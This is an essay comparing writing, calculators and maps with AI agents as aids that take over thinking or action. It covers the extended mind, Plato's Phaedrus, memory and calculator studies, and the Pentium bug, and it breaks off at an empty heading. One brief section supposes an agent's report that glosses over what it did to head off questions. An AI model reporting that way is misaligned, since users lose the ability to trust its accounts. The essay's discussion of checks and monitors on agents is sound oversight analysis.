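# Writing, calculators, maps and AI agents: handing over thinking and handing over action

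## Checking an answer and letting a machine act

Writing, pocket calculators and maps take over part of a person's mental work and produce something to read, such as a note, a total or a route. The reader still has to act on it, and can check it against something else first. An AI agent can also take the action itself. It combines a language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, with other programs that let it send emails, buy tickets, delete files or publish pages. Users of either kind of aid need a way to find its mistakes in time to prevent at least some of the harm. Psychologists, philosophers and software engineers have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly without referring to one another's work.

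### Offloading and outsourcing

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines cognitive offloading as physical action that changes how much information a person must process to do a task, and so reduces the mental load. Examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and adds that some offloading leaves the world as it was, such as counting on the fingers, while some changes an object, such as writing a note. Someone who writes a shopping list no longer has to keep twelve items in mind, but she chose the items and still does the shopping.

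The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner objects to stretching this term to cover AI. In *Offloading?*, he points out that someone who solves a problem with pencil and paper stores the intermediate steps on the page and goes on thinking. Someone who asks an AI to draft an email hands over the thinking, because the system selects the points, their order and the tone. Kirschner calls this cognitive outsourcing, by analogy with a company that pays another firm to run its payroll. On his account, asking an AI to write a draft is outsourcing, but asking it to criticise one's own draft is not.

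The line is less sharp than he makes it. He lists calculators among tools that merely support thinking, and two paragraphs later among his examples of outsourcing. The Network for Quality Digital Education's *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (2026) draws the line differently, treating outsourcing as the harmful kind of offloading. Specifying the task removes much of the confusion. A shopkeeper who totals the day's takings on a calculator offloads the arithmetic within a larger task that she directs. If a pupil's homework is ten multiplications and he does them all on the same calculator, he has outsourced the homework.

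A person who directs a task can check the result against what she already knows. A shopkeeper checking the day's total, for example, knows roughly what a Tuesday brings in. Someone who receives a finished draft has no intermediate steps to look at and must rebuild some of them to judge it. Even so, a person who outsources an entire email still has to send it herself.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have asked the more radical question of whether such aids are part of the user's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argued that some are. Their extended mind thesis rests on the principle that if people would call a process cognitive when it happened inside the head, they should also call it cognitive when it happens outside. Tetris players, for instance, take about 300 milliseconds to rotate a falling shape with a button, including the time to select the button, and about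 1,000 milliseconds to rotate it mentally. They often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit.

Clark and Chalmers borrow a distinction from the Tetris researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. An epistemic action changes the world to help someone think. A pragmatic action, such as filling a hole in a dam with cement, changes the world because someone wants the change itself. People use shopping lists and the buttons in Tetris for epistemic actions, but they give AI agents pragmatic ones as well.

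The best-known case in the paper concerns Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he learns. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the entry guides his actions the way memory guides hers.

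A notebook has to meet certain conditions to qualify, and Otto's does. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get information from it, and he automatically accepts what he reads. The entry is also there because he once consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers regard this last condition as arguable, because people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Clark later restated the other conditions in *Memento's Revenge*, where he wrote that what a person retrieves should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny. Otto's notebook meets that standard, unlike Google on a mobile phone.

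The philosopher Kim Sterelny, according to *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, objected to the extended mind thesis on the grounds that a notebook can fall into a puddle or an enemy can add false entries to it, though he later softened the point. Clark and Chalmers had already replied that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that ink has meaning only by convention, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. Clark answered that a person who pictures overlapping circles to solve a logic problem also relies on a convention, and is surely thinking.

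Whoever is right in that dispute, the conditions carefully describe what it means to rely on an aid without checking it. Otto can do this because he did his checking earlier, when he decided what to write down. If he made a mistake then, reading the notebook won't correct it. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and so walks to 51st Street. A user has never seen a language model's answer before, so they have had no earlier chance to check it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe the model as "consulted, not extended". They argue that because models tend to state wrong answers with confidence, a person who uses one well does not automatically endorse its output.

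### How an AI agent works

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. The user gives it a goal. The language model reads the goal and produces either text or a request to run another program, which might read a file, search the web, execute a command or contact an outside service. (Engineers call these programs the agent's "tools", but not in the sense of a tool that leaves the acting to a person.) The surrounding software runs the program and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. This repeats until the model produces an answer without requesting another program.

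Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives a worked example for its programming agent, Claude Code. A user asks it to fix the failing tests for a file named auth.ts. Tests are small programs that check whether software does what it should. On its first pass, the agent runs the tests and three fail. On its second, it reads the file and the tests. On its third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three succeed. It then reports that it has fixed the bug. The user's only part in this was to type a one-sentence request and read a one-sentence report.

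Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a model without callable programs can only respond with text. Given the same request, a chatbot limited to text would suggest a correction. The programmer would read it, paste it into the file, run the tests and return with the error messages if they failed. The model might be the same in both cases, but with the chatbot a person would make the change and observe the results.

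Many of an agent's steps change nothing. Anthropic's software can run several read-only requests at once, but it runs requests that modify files or systems one at a time so that they don't conflict. Feng and colleagues count fetching information from a website as an action. For questions about checking, it is more useful to count only steps that change something outside the conversation without a person carrying them out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related distinction between tools and agents in the early 2010s. Automation researchers had earlier divided a task into four stages, the last of which is carrying out the action.

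An agent's designers partly decide how far it proceeds alone. Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability from its autonomy, which is the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

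### Four questions about a check

A check compares a result, or a proposed action, with something other than the system's own word. How much protection it gives depends on the answers to four questions:

- Is there an independent way to test the result?
- What does the test cost?
- Does it come before or after the effect?
- Can anyone undo the effect?

In the example above, a user can check the agent's work independently by running the three tests again, but not by reading its closing message. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) gives a similar case, in which two versions of a file conflict and an agent reports that it kept the newer one. The report would read the same whether it was a true account or a gloss that headed off further questions. A user could tell which it was from the record of changed lines and a reason that can be tested, such as that the older version still referred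 to a part of the system that no longer existed. Lumbroso argues more broadly that a person can approve an output while understanding nothing about it.

Whether a result can be tested also depends on who is checking it. Lumbroso had AI systems build a mobile application in a programming language he did not need to read. He could test whether each intended function worked, but only someone else could verify the reasons behind the code. This is one developer's account of his own project, but most people who delegate specialist work will recognise his position. The form of the action also affects whether a mistake can be detected. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to insert text after line 12 of a file. If the file has changed in the meantime, the text goes in the wrong place and no error appears, because the instruction contains nothing to compare with the file.

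In practice, checks most often fail because they are expensive. *Look Before You Leap* describes tests, a second model's review and a human reader as valuable but expensive, and notes that no person can audit every action of a fast agent. Expensive checks also have gaps, since a test will pass if it does not cover the damaged part. The paper proposes a fixed program that admits or refuses each action before it runs. The program's designers have to balance the share of hidden errors among admitted actions against the share of all actions that the program correctly admits, because refusing every action would let no errors through but would also block every correct action.

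*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling agents, distinguishes three points at which a system can check an agent's work. It can examine the whole plan before anything happens, which allows it to reject the plan before any irreversible effect. This requires a complete plan, and an agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one often doesn't have one. The system can also examine each action just before it runs, without knowing what the agent will do later. Or it can examine the record when the task is over, which helps with auditing and learning but comes too late to prevent harm. In ordinary use, the check often comes after the task. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, and the agent writes it, runs the tests and hands back the finished work for the user to look at.

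Checking an action after it happens is still very useful if someone can reverse the effect. *GoEX* (2024), a design for software that runs agents, has people judge outcomes after the fact. It limits the risk by confining the damage an agent can do and by offering an undo wherever possible. The software might, for example, copy an email before deleting it. Claude Code likewise saves a file's contents before editing it, so the user can restore them. Anthropic warns that these snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases and online services.

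When an agent acts beyond the user's own machine, it can be hard to find out what happened. If the connection drops after the agent places an order but before the shop's server replies, the order may or may not have gone through, and trying again may buy the goods twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first request did not run, or if the service recognises and ignores repeats. Restoring an earlier state does not solve the problem, because the agent may then phrase the request slightly differently and the server may take it for a new one. Cordon, one of the systems in that study, holds actions that affect outside systems in an outbox until it has validated them.

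### When a check is worth making

A simple rule ties the four questions together. It is an illustration made for this text and comes from no source. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a mistake, d the chance that the check catches it, L the loss that catching it averts, and c the cost of checking.

Suppose a $500 payment to a supplier has a 2 per cent chance of having the wrong account number. Comparing the number with the supplier's last invoice takes a few minutes, worth $2, and catches nine errors in ten. Before the payment goes out, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $500, or $9, well above its cost. After the payment, L shrinks to the amount that can still be recovered. If the bank would recover only $50 on average, the same check is worth 90 cents and no longer pays. At a cost of $2, the check pays before the payment if errors occur more often than about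 once in 225 payments, but afterwards only if they occur more often than about once in 22. If the bank can recover nothing, checking afterwards doesn't pay at any error rate.

The variable d depends on what the user knows. Someone who approves a command without understanding it has a d close to zero, so the check is a waste even if it takes one second. Checking later can raise d but lower L, because a mistake is often easier to see once it has happened, when there is less left to save. The rule also doesn't count what the user learns from a check. Even if a late check saves nothing, the user may learn not to delegate that kind of payment again, which would lower p next time.

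### The claim that agents differ in kind

With a note, a total or a route, L is still whole when the user reads the result, because nothing happens until a person acts. Many users skip the check, but they have the chance to make it. With an agent, they have that chance only where a designer or user has provided for it. Recent versions of Claude Code, for example, start interactive sessions by default in a mode where a second program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. The user can switch to a mode that asks. According to the international report summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the greater autonomy of agents makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

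This leads to the claim under test, that AI agents differ in kind from writing, calculators and maps because an agent's actions take effect before the user checks them. The claim is about the order of events, so it would hold even if agents made fewer mistakes than the older aids. If it is right, people who delegate to an agent have to work out what could go wrong, how they would notice, and whether anyone could fix it before the agent starts, while a map reader can leave these questions until the map is open.

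## Writing as outside memory, from Plato to search engines

By the fourth century BC, people were already arguing about how writing affects those who use it. The best-known early objections come from Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue between Socrates and Phaedrus, a younger man who loves speeches. The Perseus Digital Library publishes Harold Fowler's translation.

### The argument of the *Phaedrus*

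Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented arithmetic, astronomy, dice and letters. Theuth shows his inventions to King Thamus and promises that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that the inventor of an art is not the person to judge its usefulness. He predicts that people who trust written marks outside themselves will stop practising their memory, and says Theuth has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He adds that they will read many things without instruction and seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant.

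Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories. Socrates answers that people were once content to listen to an oak or a rock, as long as it spoke the truth, whereas Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking and where he comes from. Socrates's advice to judge a statement by its truth is good, but Thamus's untaught reader can't easily follow it because he has only the text.

Socrates then argues in his own voice that written words are useful only for reminding someone who already knows the subject. He compares them to figures in a painting, which look alive but stay silent when anyone questions them. A reader who asks what a passage means gets the same words again. A text also circulates among people who understand it and people who don't, and it needs its author to defend it against unfair attacks.

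He prefers words that a teacher plants in a learner's mind by question and answer, because the learner can defend them and pass them on. He says a sensible farmer sows his serious crop in suitable soil and waits eight months for it, and plants a "garden of Adonis", which blooms in eight days, only for fun. A wise man will likewise write for amusement, and to store up reminders for a forgetful old age.

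The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* finds a further complaint in the passage, that readers tend to defer to the author's authority instead of inquiring for themselves. It also notes that Plato made this criticism of writing in writing, and scholars still disagree about whether his dialogues escape it. Hatab (2007), in *Writing Knowledge in the Soul*, argues that Plato was not defending speech against writing, since the methods Socrates recommends, such as definition and division into classes, are skills of literate people.

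### Memory and understanding

Thamus complains that people who write things down remember less, and that people who read without a teacher understand less than they suppose. Either complaint could be true without the other, since a pupil can recite a proof of Pythagoras's theorem without following it, and a mathematician can follow a proof that she has to look up every time.

Forgetting and lack of understanding affect checking differently. Someone who has forgotten a fact loses little while he has a note of it. He is in trouble if he loses the note, or if someone alters it and he no longer remembers enough to notice. Someone who doesn't understand the note can miss a mistake even while reading it. Socrates can make an exception for people who already know the subject because they can recognise a wrong reminder.

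### What a reader can check

Suppose a farmer has a written record that a neighbour borrowed twelve sacks of grain and will return them after the harvest. He can reread it to settle what they agreed. If the neighbour kept a copy, comparing the two would expose a mistake or later change in one of them. Matching copies wouldn't prove that twelve sacks changed hands, because both could contain the same error. The farmer would need evidence from outside the record to prove that, such as a witness who helped load the cart.

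Rereading takes seconds, while finding the witness might take a day. Either way, the farmer can check before he demands his grain. He must be able to read, or find a reader he trusts, and he must know something about grain. If a copyist had turned twelve sacks into 1,200, a farmer would see at once that the neighbour had nowhere to put them, but a clerk in a distant city might copy the figure without questioning it.

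These checks depend on a text repeating itself, which is what Socrates complains about. Hatab points out that readers can return to a fixed text and look for inconsistencies, whereas oral poetry changes with each retelling. If the farmer's record changed every time he consulted it, he couldn't check anything by rereading it.

### Literacy and thought

Some twentieth-century scholars concluded that writing had changed how people think. In 1963, the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that written records let people compare statements from different times and notice contradictions they would miss in speech. Goody later added that lists and tables, which have no close equivalent in conversation, push people to sort things into explicit categories. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), arguing that writing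 restructures consciousness and makes sustained analytic thought possible. He also observed that people were objecting to computers for the same reasons Plato had objected to writing.

These arguments rest largely on history and on comparisons between societies. But most people learn to read at school, where they also learn to sit tests and explain their reasoning to a teacher. A comparison of literate and illiterate adults therefore measures the effects of schooling along with those of literacy.

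By studying the Vai of Liberia, the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole could separate the effects of becoming literate from the effects of attending school, as they explain in *Literacy without Schooling*. The Vai had invented a script for their own language, with a sign for each syllable. They taught it to one another outside school and used it mostly for letters and personal records. Other Vai learned Arabic script to study the Qur'an, or English at government schools, and many could not read at all. Scribner and Cole (1978) describe combining anthropological fieldwork with psychological experiments. The fieldwork ran from 1973 to 1978, according to Spinuzzi's (2018) review of their 1981 book, *The Psychology of Literacy*. More than 1,000 people took the tests, and about half of those literate in Vai had never had formal schooling, according to PaperBackSwap's description of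 the book.

Literacy in Vai alone did not bring the broad gains in abstraction and logical reasoning that theories like Goody's predicted. English schooling did improve performance on several tests, especially when people had to explain their answers.

Literacy did help with tasks that resembled its everyday uses. People who read Vai were better at joining separately spoken syllables into a sentence. They were also better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, which is much like writing a letter. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at recalling a list that grew one word at a time, much as students memorize verses. They had no advantage on other memory tests.

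Nobody assigned these adults to their scripts at random, so those who learned one may have differed from the rest beforehand. Even so, the study counts against both Theuth and Thamus. How people used writing mattered more than whether they had it, and some used it to train their memories. The study also suggests that learning to read doesn't by itself make people good judges of what they read.

### Facts that people expect to look up

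Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner tested a modern version of Thamus's first complaint in four experiments published in *Science* in 2011. In the second, participants read and typed 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain." Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and the other half believed it would be erased. The group that expected the statements to be erased recalled about 30 per cent of them afterwards, compared with about 20 per cent for the group that expected them to be saved. Telling people to memorise the statements made no significant difference.

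In the third experiment, participants had to say whether a statement was exactly the one they had read. They were right 93 per cent of the time for statements they believed had been erased and 85 to 88 per cent for those they believed had been saved. In the fourth, participants remembered the folder that held a statement 49 per cent of the time but the statement itself only 23 per cent of the time. The folders had an advantage in this comparison, because there were only a handful of them and the experimenters gave a hint.

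The first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants answered trivia questions and then named the colour in which words were displayed. After hard questions, they took an average of 712 milliseconds for words about computers and 591 for other words. The researchers interpreted the delay as a sign that computers were already on participants' minds.

Attempts to repeat this first experiment have failed. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues found no significant effect, either in their first round of testing or after adding a second, according to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications. Sparrow objected that they had shown participants each word more than once and had changed a memory task that ran alongside. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) reports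 another attempt, in Germany, that addressed these objections. After hard questions, its 89 participants took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to other words. The data were five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The paper also criticises the original analysis for singling out four words, including "Google" and "Yahoo", without explaining why.

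The finding about memory has a more mixed record. Researchers at a 2018 psychology meeting described repeated failures to find that people remember erased information better than saved information, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Later experiments did find the difference, but only when a practice round had first shown participants that the saving worked. People who had seen the saving fail seem to have kept relying on their own memories.

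The clearest evidence comes from simpler tests with word lists. Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, had participants type lists of 20 words. During the tests on the first three lists, participants could look at what they had typed, and they got about 97 per cent right. On the fourth they could not, and the experimenters had warned only half of them. In the first experiment, participants who had been warned recalled 47 per cent of the words, and those who had not recalled 24 per cent. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 43 and 26 per cent.

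Participants who expected to have their list made less effort to memorise the words. In the first experiment, 40 per cent of them reported using a memory strategy, such as linking the words into a story, compared with 82 per cent of those who knew they would not have the list. This explained only part of the gap. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* reports that people who relied on lists also remembered less about how the words were related. If that holds for richer material than word lists, Thamus's two complaints are more closely connected than they look, because understanding a subject depends partly on remembering how its parts fit together.

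*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles. We can learn little about memory from its average, because the comparisons include measures of brain activity and of people's confidence in their own intelligence.

Thamus's warning about forgetting probably holds for items people expect to look up. None of these experiments shows that people's general ability to remember declines, and the loss appears only when the stored copy is unavailable. Saving one file before studying another can even help people remember the second. There is also little reason to blame the internet in particular. As the British Psychological Society pointed out, the 2011 experiments didn't use it, and notebooks or friends might have produced similar results.

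### Texts that have effects

People write orders, contracts and laws to make things happen, but they depend on readers to act on them. In the *Iliad*, King Proetus sends Bellerophon to Lycia with a folded tablet meant to get him killed. The king of Lycia reads it and sends Bellerophon to fight a monster, the Chimera, expecting him to die. When Bellerophon survives this and several other trials, the king relents and gives him his daughter in marriage.

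A contract is a harder case. The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use some words to do something, such as make a promise, rather than to describe it. When a tenant signs a lease, he takes on a duty to pay rent even if nobody reads the lease again. But he can read it first and signs it himself, and no money moves until he pays or a court makes him.

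Having a person read a text before it takes effect doesn't guarantee a useful check, and laws are an example. Towards the end of the *Phaedrus*, in the Perseus Digital Library text, Socrates says that a lawgiver disgraces himself if he thinks a political document has great certainty and clarity. He adds that Solon, who wrote laws for Athens, deserves to be called a philosopher only if he can defend them in discussion. An official who applies a law usually can't question its author. He may see that the law will do harm in a particular case and still have no power to set it aside. To prevent a mistake, a reader needs both the knowledge to spot it and permission to refuse to act on the text.

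Recording is hardest to separate from acting when a machine carries out the text. Suppose a woman writes to her bank asking it to pay her landlord £900 on the first of every month. A clerk who handled each payment by hand might remember that she had moved out and ask her about it. A computer with the same instruction will go on paying until someone cancels it. The words are the same in both cases, so an instruction isn't safe just because it is only writing. A person who reads it before the money moves, and is free to question it, protects the customer.

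This counts against a sharp division between texts and machines that act, but it supports the narrower claim about the order of events. Once the computer replaces the clerk, the customer has to catch any mistake when she writes the instruction, unless the bank gives her another chance before each payment. She still chooses the amount and the payee herself, whereas someone who gives an AI agent a goal may leave both choices to the agent.

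## Pocket calculators and how people catch a wrong result

A calculator usually gives its user a number she has never seen before. She can't check it against her memory, as she could with a note she wrote, so she has to do some arithmetic of her own. When cheap calculators reached schools in the 1970s, teachers argued about whether children who used them would still learn enough arithmetic.

### The classroom dispute

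In 1974 the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics encouraged teachers to use calculators in class. A calculator that could only add, subtract, multiply and divide then cost nearly $50, according to *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000), and very few classrooms had one. Prices soon fell. *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) cites a national assessment in which 75 per cent of 9-year-olds and 85 per cent of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or had one available.

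Many teachers were unconvinced. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025), which compares generative AI with calculators and navigation systems, cites a magazine survey from the mid-1970s in which 72 per cent of respondents opposed giving seventh graders calculators. Opponents feared that pupils would come to depend on calculators and lose their arithmetic skills through lack of practice. Supporters replied that pupils who spent less time on routine sums could solve harder and more relevant problems. Some supporters went further, and *Calculators in the Classroom* (MCATA, 1977), a collection for mathematics teachers in Alberta, includes an article called "Computational Skill is Passé".

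Even in 1982, fewer than a fifth of American elementary teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons. *Lets Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986) complained that opponents were ignoring more than 150 studies from the previous ten years, and that pupils who used calculators scored at least as high as those who did not in 97 per cent of cases. That figure includes every study that found no difference, so it is weaker evidence for calculators than it sounds. Neubauer, who reviewed a smaller set of documents at the time, concluded that elementary pupils should not use calculators until they had learned the basics.

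The argument continued after the decade ended. In a later debate published by the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, one contributor noted that people often blamed calculators for American pupils' weak mathematics, and that critics in California and elsewhere wanted to ban calculators from elementary schools.

### What the classroom studies found

Two meta-analyses measured how much scores differed between pupils who used calculators and pupils who did not, instead of counting studies for and against. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986, and Aimee Ellington pooled 54, mostly later ones, in 2003. Both reported effect sizes, calculated here as the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect size of 0.2 would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

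Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, a review of evidence for English schools, give these figures for the two analyses:

| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculators in the test | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, calculators allowed in the test | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 (leaving out grades 4 and 7) | 0.22 |
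| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The first row is the most relevant to the opponents' fear. Pupils who had learned with calculators did about as well without them as pupils who had never used them in class. The large gains in the second row are less surprising, since they partly measure what the calculator can do.

The effect of using calculators varied with age. Across seven studies of grade 4 pupils, who are nine or ten, Hembree and Dessart found an effect of −0.15 on calculation without calculators. Ellington's earlier dissertation, which pooled 53 studies, found that average pupils up to grade 8 neither gained nor lost paper-and-pencil skills, while average high school pupils gained. Most of the studies tested pupils soon after the teaching, and too few tested them again later to show whether the skills lasted.

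Other evidence also suggests more caution with younger children. Hodgen and colleagues describe an analysis of international test results from 2007. At about age ten, pupils did worse in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it. At about age fourteen, pupils did better in countries with unrestricted use than in those with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this can't show that calculators caused either result. An English project is a better guide to how to use calculators. Teachers taught children mental methods from an early age and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. Those children later understood arithmetic better than a comparison group and used calculators less.

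These studies mostly measured whether pupils could calculate. Noticing that a displayed answer is wrong is a different skill that needs its own methods.

### Three ways to check 487 × 36

Suppose an office manager is ordering 36 chairs at £487 each. She multiplies 487 by 36 on a calculator and gets 17,532. She can check that number in at least three ways before she pays.

The quickest check is to estimate. Since 487 is a little less than 500, the answer should be a little less than 500 × 36, or 18,000. She can also set limits by rounding both numbers down, which gives 400 × 30, or 12,000, and then rounding both up, which gives 500 × 40, or 20,000. Any answer outside those limits must be wrong. Craghead (1991) calls this method "rounding and range" in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*.

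She can also check the answer by dividing. Division undoes multiplication, so 17,532 ÷ 36 should give 487, and it does. This takes a second calculation, on the same machine or on paper.

The third test, casting out nines, uses only the digits. She adds the digits of each number, and adds again until one digit is left, counting a nine as zero. For 487, the digits add up to 19, then 10, then 1. For 36, they add up to 9, which counts as zero. Multiplying 1 by 0 gives 0, so the digits of the answer should also reduce to zero. They add up to 18, then 9, so the answer passes. The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a whole number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder.

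Each test misses some mistakes:

| Wrong answer | Mistake | Estimate | Dividing back by 36 | Casting out nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175,320 | Typing 4,870 for 487 | Catches it | Gives 4,870, so catches it | Misses it |
| 16,812 | Typing 467 for 487 | Misses it | Gives 467, so catches it | Misses it |
| 17,045 | Typing 35 for 36 | Misses it | Gives 473.47, so catches it | Catches it |
| 17,352 | Swapping two digits while copying the answer | Misses it | Gives 482, so catches it | Misses it |

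Casting out nines does badly here partly because 36 is a multiple of nine, so any whole number multiplied by 36 will pass. If she had been ordering 35 chairs, the test would have caught the 467. The test never catches swapped digits, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the whole numbers, about one in nine would pass.

Dividing back catches all four mistakes, but only if she compares the result with the price on the order form. If she misread the form and the chairs cost £437, she will use 487 in every test and the answer will pass all three. The tests also don't show whether she was right to multiply. To judge that, she has to know what the number is supposed to represent.

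Sometimes that knowledge is enough on its own. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic* gives the example of someone who adds up ten items costing less than a dollar each and gets $110.40. Ten such items must cost less than $10, so she can reject the total without redoing the sum. In each of these cases, the user needs some number sense but doesn't need to know how the calculator's circuit works.

### Calculators rigged to give wrong answers

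In 1980 Robert Reys and three colleagues asked pupils and adults who were good at estimating to check their estimates on a calculator that the researchers had wired to give wrong answers. Craghead reports that even these people usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed their own estimate was wrong. He doesn't give the size of the errors or the number of people who accepted them.

Their deference was reasonable, because calculators are rarely wrong and an estimate is expected to be a little off. A person who has worked out only a single figure has no clear way to tell when the difference is too large to be her own error. With the limits of 12,000 and 20,000 from the example above, she would know that an answer of 25,000 was impossible, however rough her estimate was.

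*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) reports fuller figures from three experiments with American undergraduates. In the first, 240 students answered questions on a computer with an on-screen calculator. For half of them, the calculator was rigged to add 15 per cent to the correct answer on two of six problems. It gave 1994 − 1942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of about 564. The researchers counted students as suspicious of the calculator if they retyped the whole calculation or entered the correct answer despite the display.

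Among students who used the calculator, 20 out of 94 were suspicious of the first wrong answer and 8 out of 109 were suspicious of the second. Only 4 of the 120 students with the rigged version mentioned a problem with it when the experimenters asked for feedback at the end. The subtraction was easy to check, since a number ending in 4 minus a number ending in 2 must end in 2. Some students had to wait four seconds for each answer, which might have encouraged them to work it out themselves, but the delay had no clear effect.

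In the second experiment, with 120 students at another university, the calculator added 120 per cent to the correct answer instead of 15. It gave 1994 − 1942 as 114, and 53 of 87 users were suspicious. For the division it gave more than double the correct answer, but only 16 of 110 users reacted. The researchers also added errors that broke basic rules of arithmetic. When the calculator gave −9 × −7 as a negative number, 42 of 72 users were suspicious. When it gave 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, which is larger than either number, 26 of 99 were.

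Wording made a large difference in this experiment. Some students saw only "1,994 minus 1,942", while others had to work out the age of a grandmother born in 1942. The second group, who could notice that hardly anyone lives to 114, were more likely to be suspicious. When LaCour and colleagues compared the experiments, they found no significant sign that larger errors alone made students more suspicious. Suspicion increased when students also had a familiar situation to compare the answer with.

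In the third experiment, 122 students had a chance to win a $5 gift card if they did well. They scored higher on the mathematics questions than the earlier groups but were no more suspicious of the calculator. On the two original problems, 53 of 96 users (55 per cent) and 28 of 94 (30 per cent) reacted. (The percentages printed in the paper don't match these counts.) In all three experiments, students with better numeracy were more likely to be suspicious but no less likely to use the calculator.

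The method probably missed some students who had doubts but submitted the displayed answer anyway. The experimenters had told them that they were testing a tutoring program, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them, so skipping a check may even have been sensible by the rule for when a check is worth making. But most students accepted several of the errors even though they could have checked the answers in seconds, before anything depended on them.

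Retyping the calculation didn't help either, because the rigged calculator repeated its error every time. Retyping catches typing mistakes, but a student who suspects the calculator itself needs a different method.

### The Pentium fault

In 1994 the Pentium, a personal computer processor that Intel had released the year before, gave wrong answers that almost nobody could have noticed. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using several computers to study twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. He was adding up their reciprocals, so he needed an enormous number of very precise divisions.

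According to *Intel*, a history published by Abort Retry Fail, Nicely noticed inconsistent results on 13 June, after adding three Pentium computers to his laboratory. By 19 October he had ruled out every cause except the hardware. His evidence included dividing 1 by 824,633,702,441, which gave a wrong result on three Pentiums and a correct one on several machines with older Intel processors. He wrote to Intel on 24 October. The company told him little except that it knew of the problem, so he wrote to other people.

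MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* describes how Terje Mathisen reproduced Nicely's example within hours of hearing about it, wrote a short test program and posted the news online on 3 November. A day later Andreas Kaiser, in Germany, posted two dozen numbers whose reciprocals the Pentium calculated to about seven significant digits instead of about sixteen. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, saw a pattern in Kaiser's list and worked out how the Pentium was dividing. The chip used a table of stored values to choose each step, and some entries were missing.

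Coe also found a division with a larger error. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, the faulty chip gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. An estimate would not catch this error, since both answers are close to 4 ÷ 3. Multiplying back would catch it, because the faulty quotient times 3,145,727 is 256 less than 4,195,835. But a user would have had to try this test on a pair of numbers that triggered the fault, and only about one pair in nine billion did.

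Intel calculated that an average user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. If that was right, about 37 people in every million would encounter it each year, and few of them would have reason to doubt the result. Nicely found it because he did far more divisions than most people, needed many correct digits and had older machines for comparison. Ken Shirriff recounts in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) that Intel called the fault "an extremely minor technical problem". After weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

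### Relying on other people's tests

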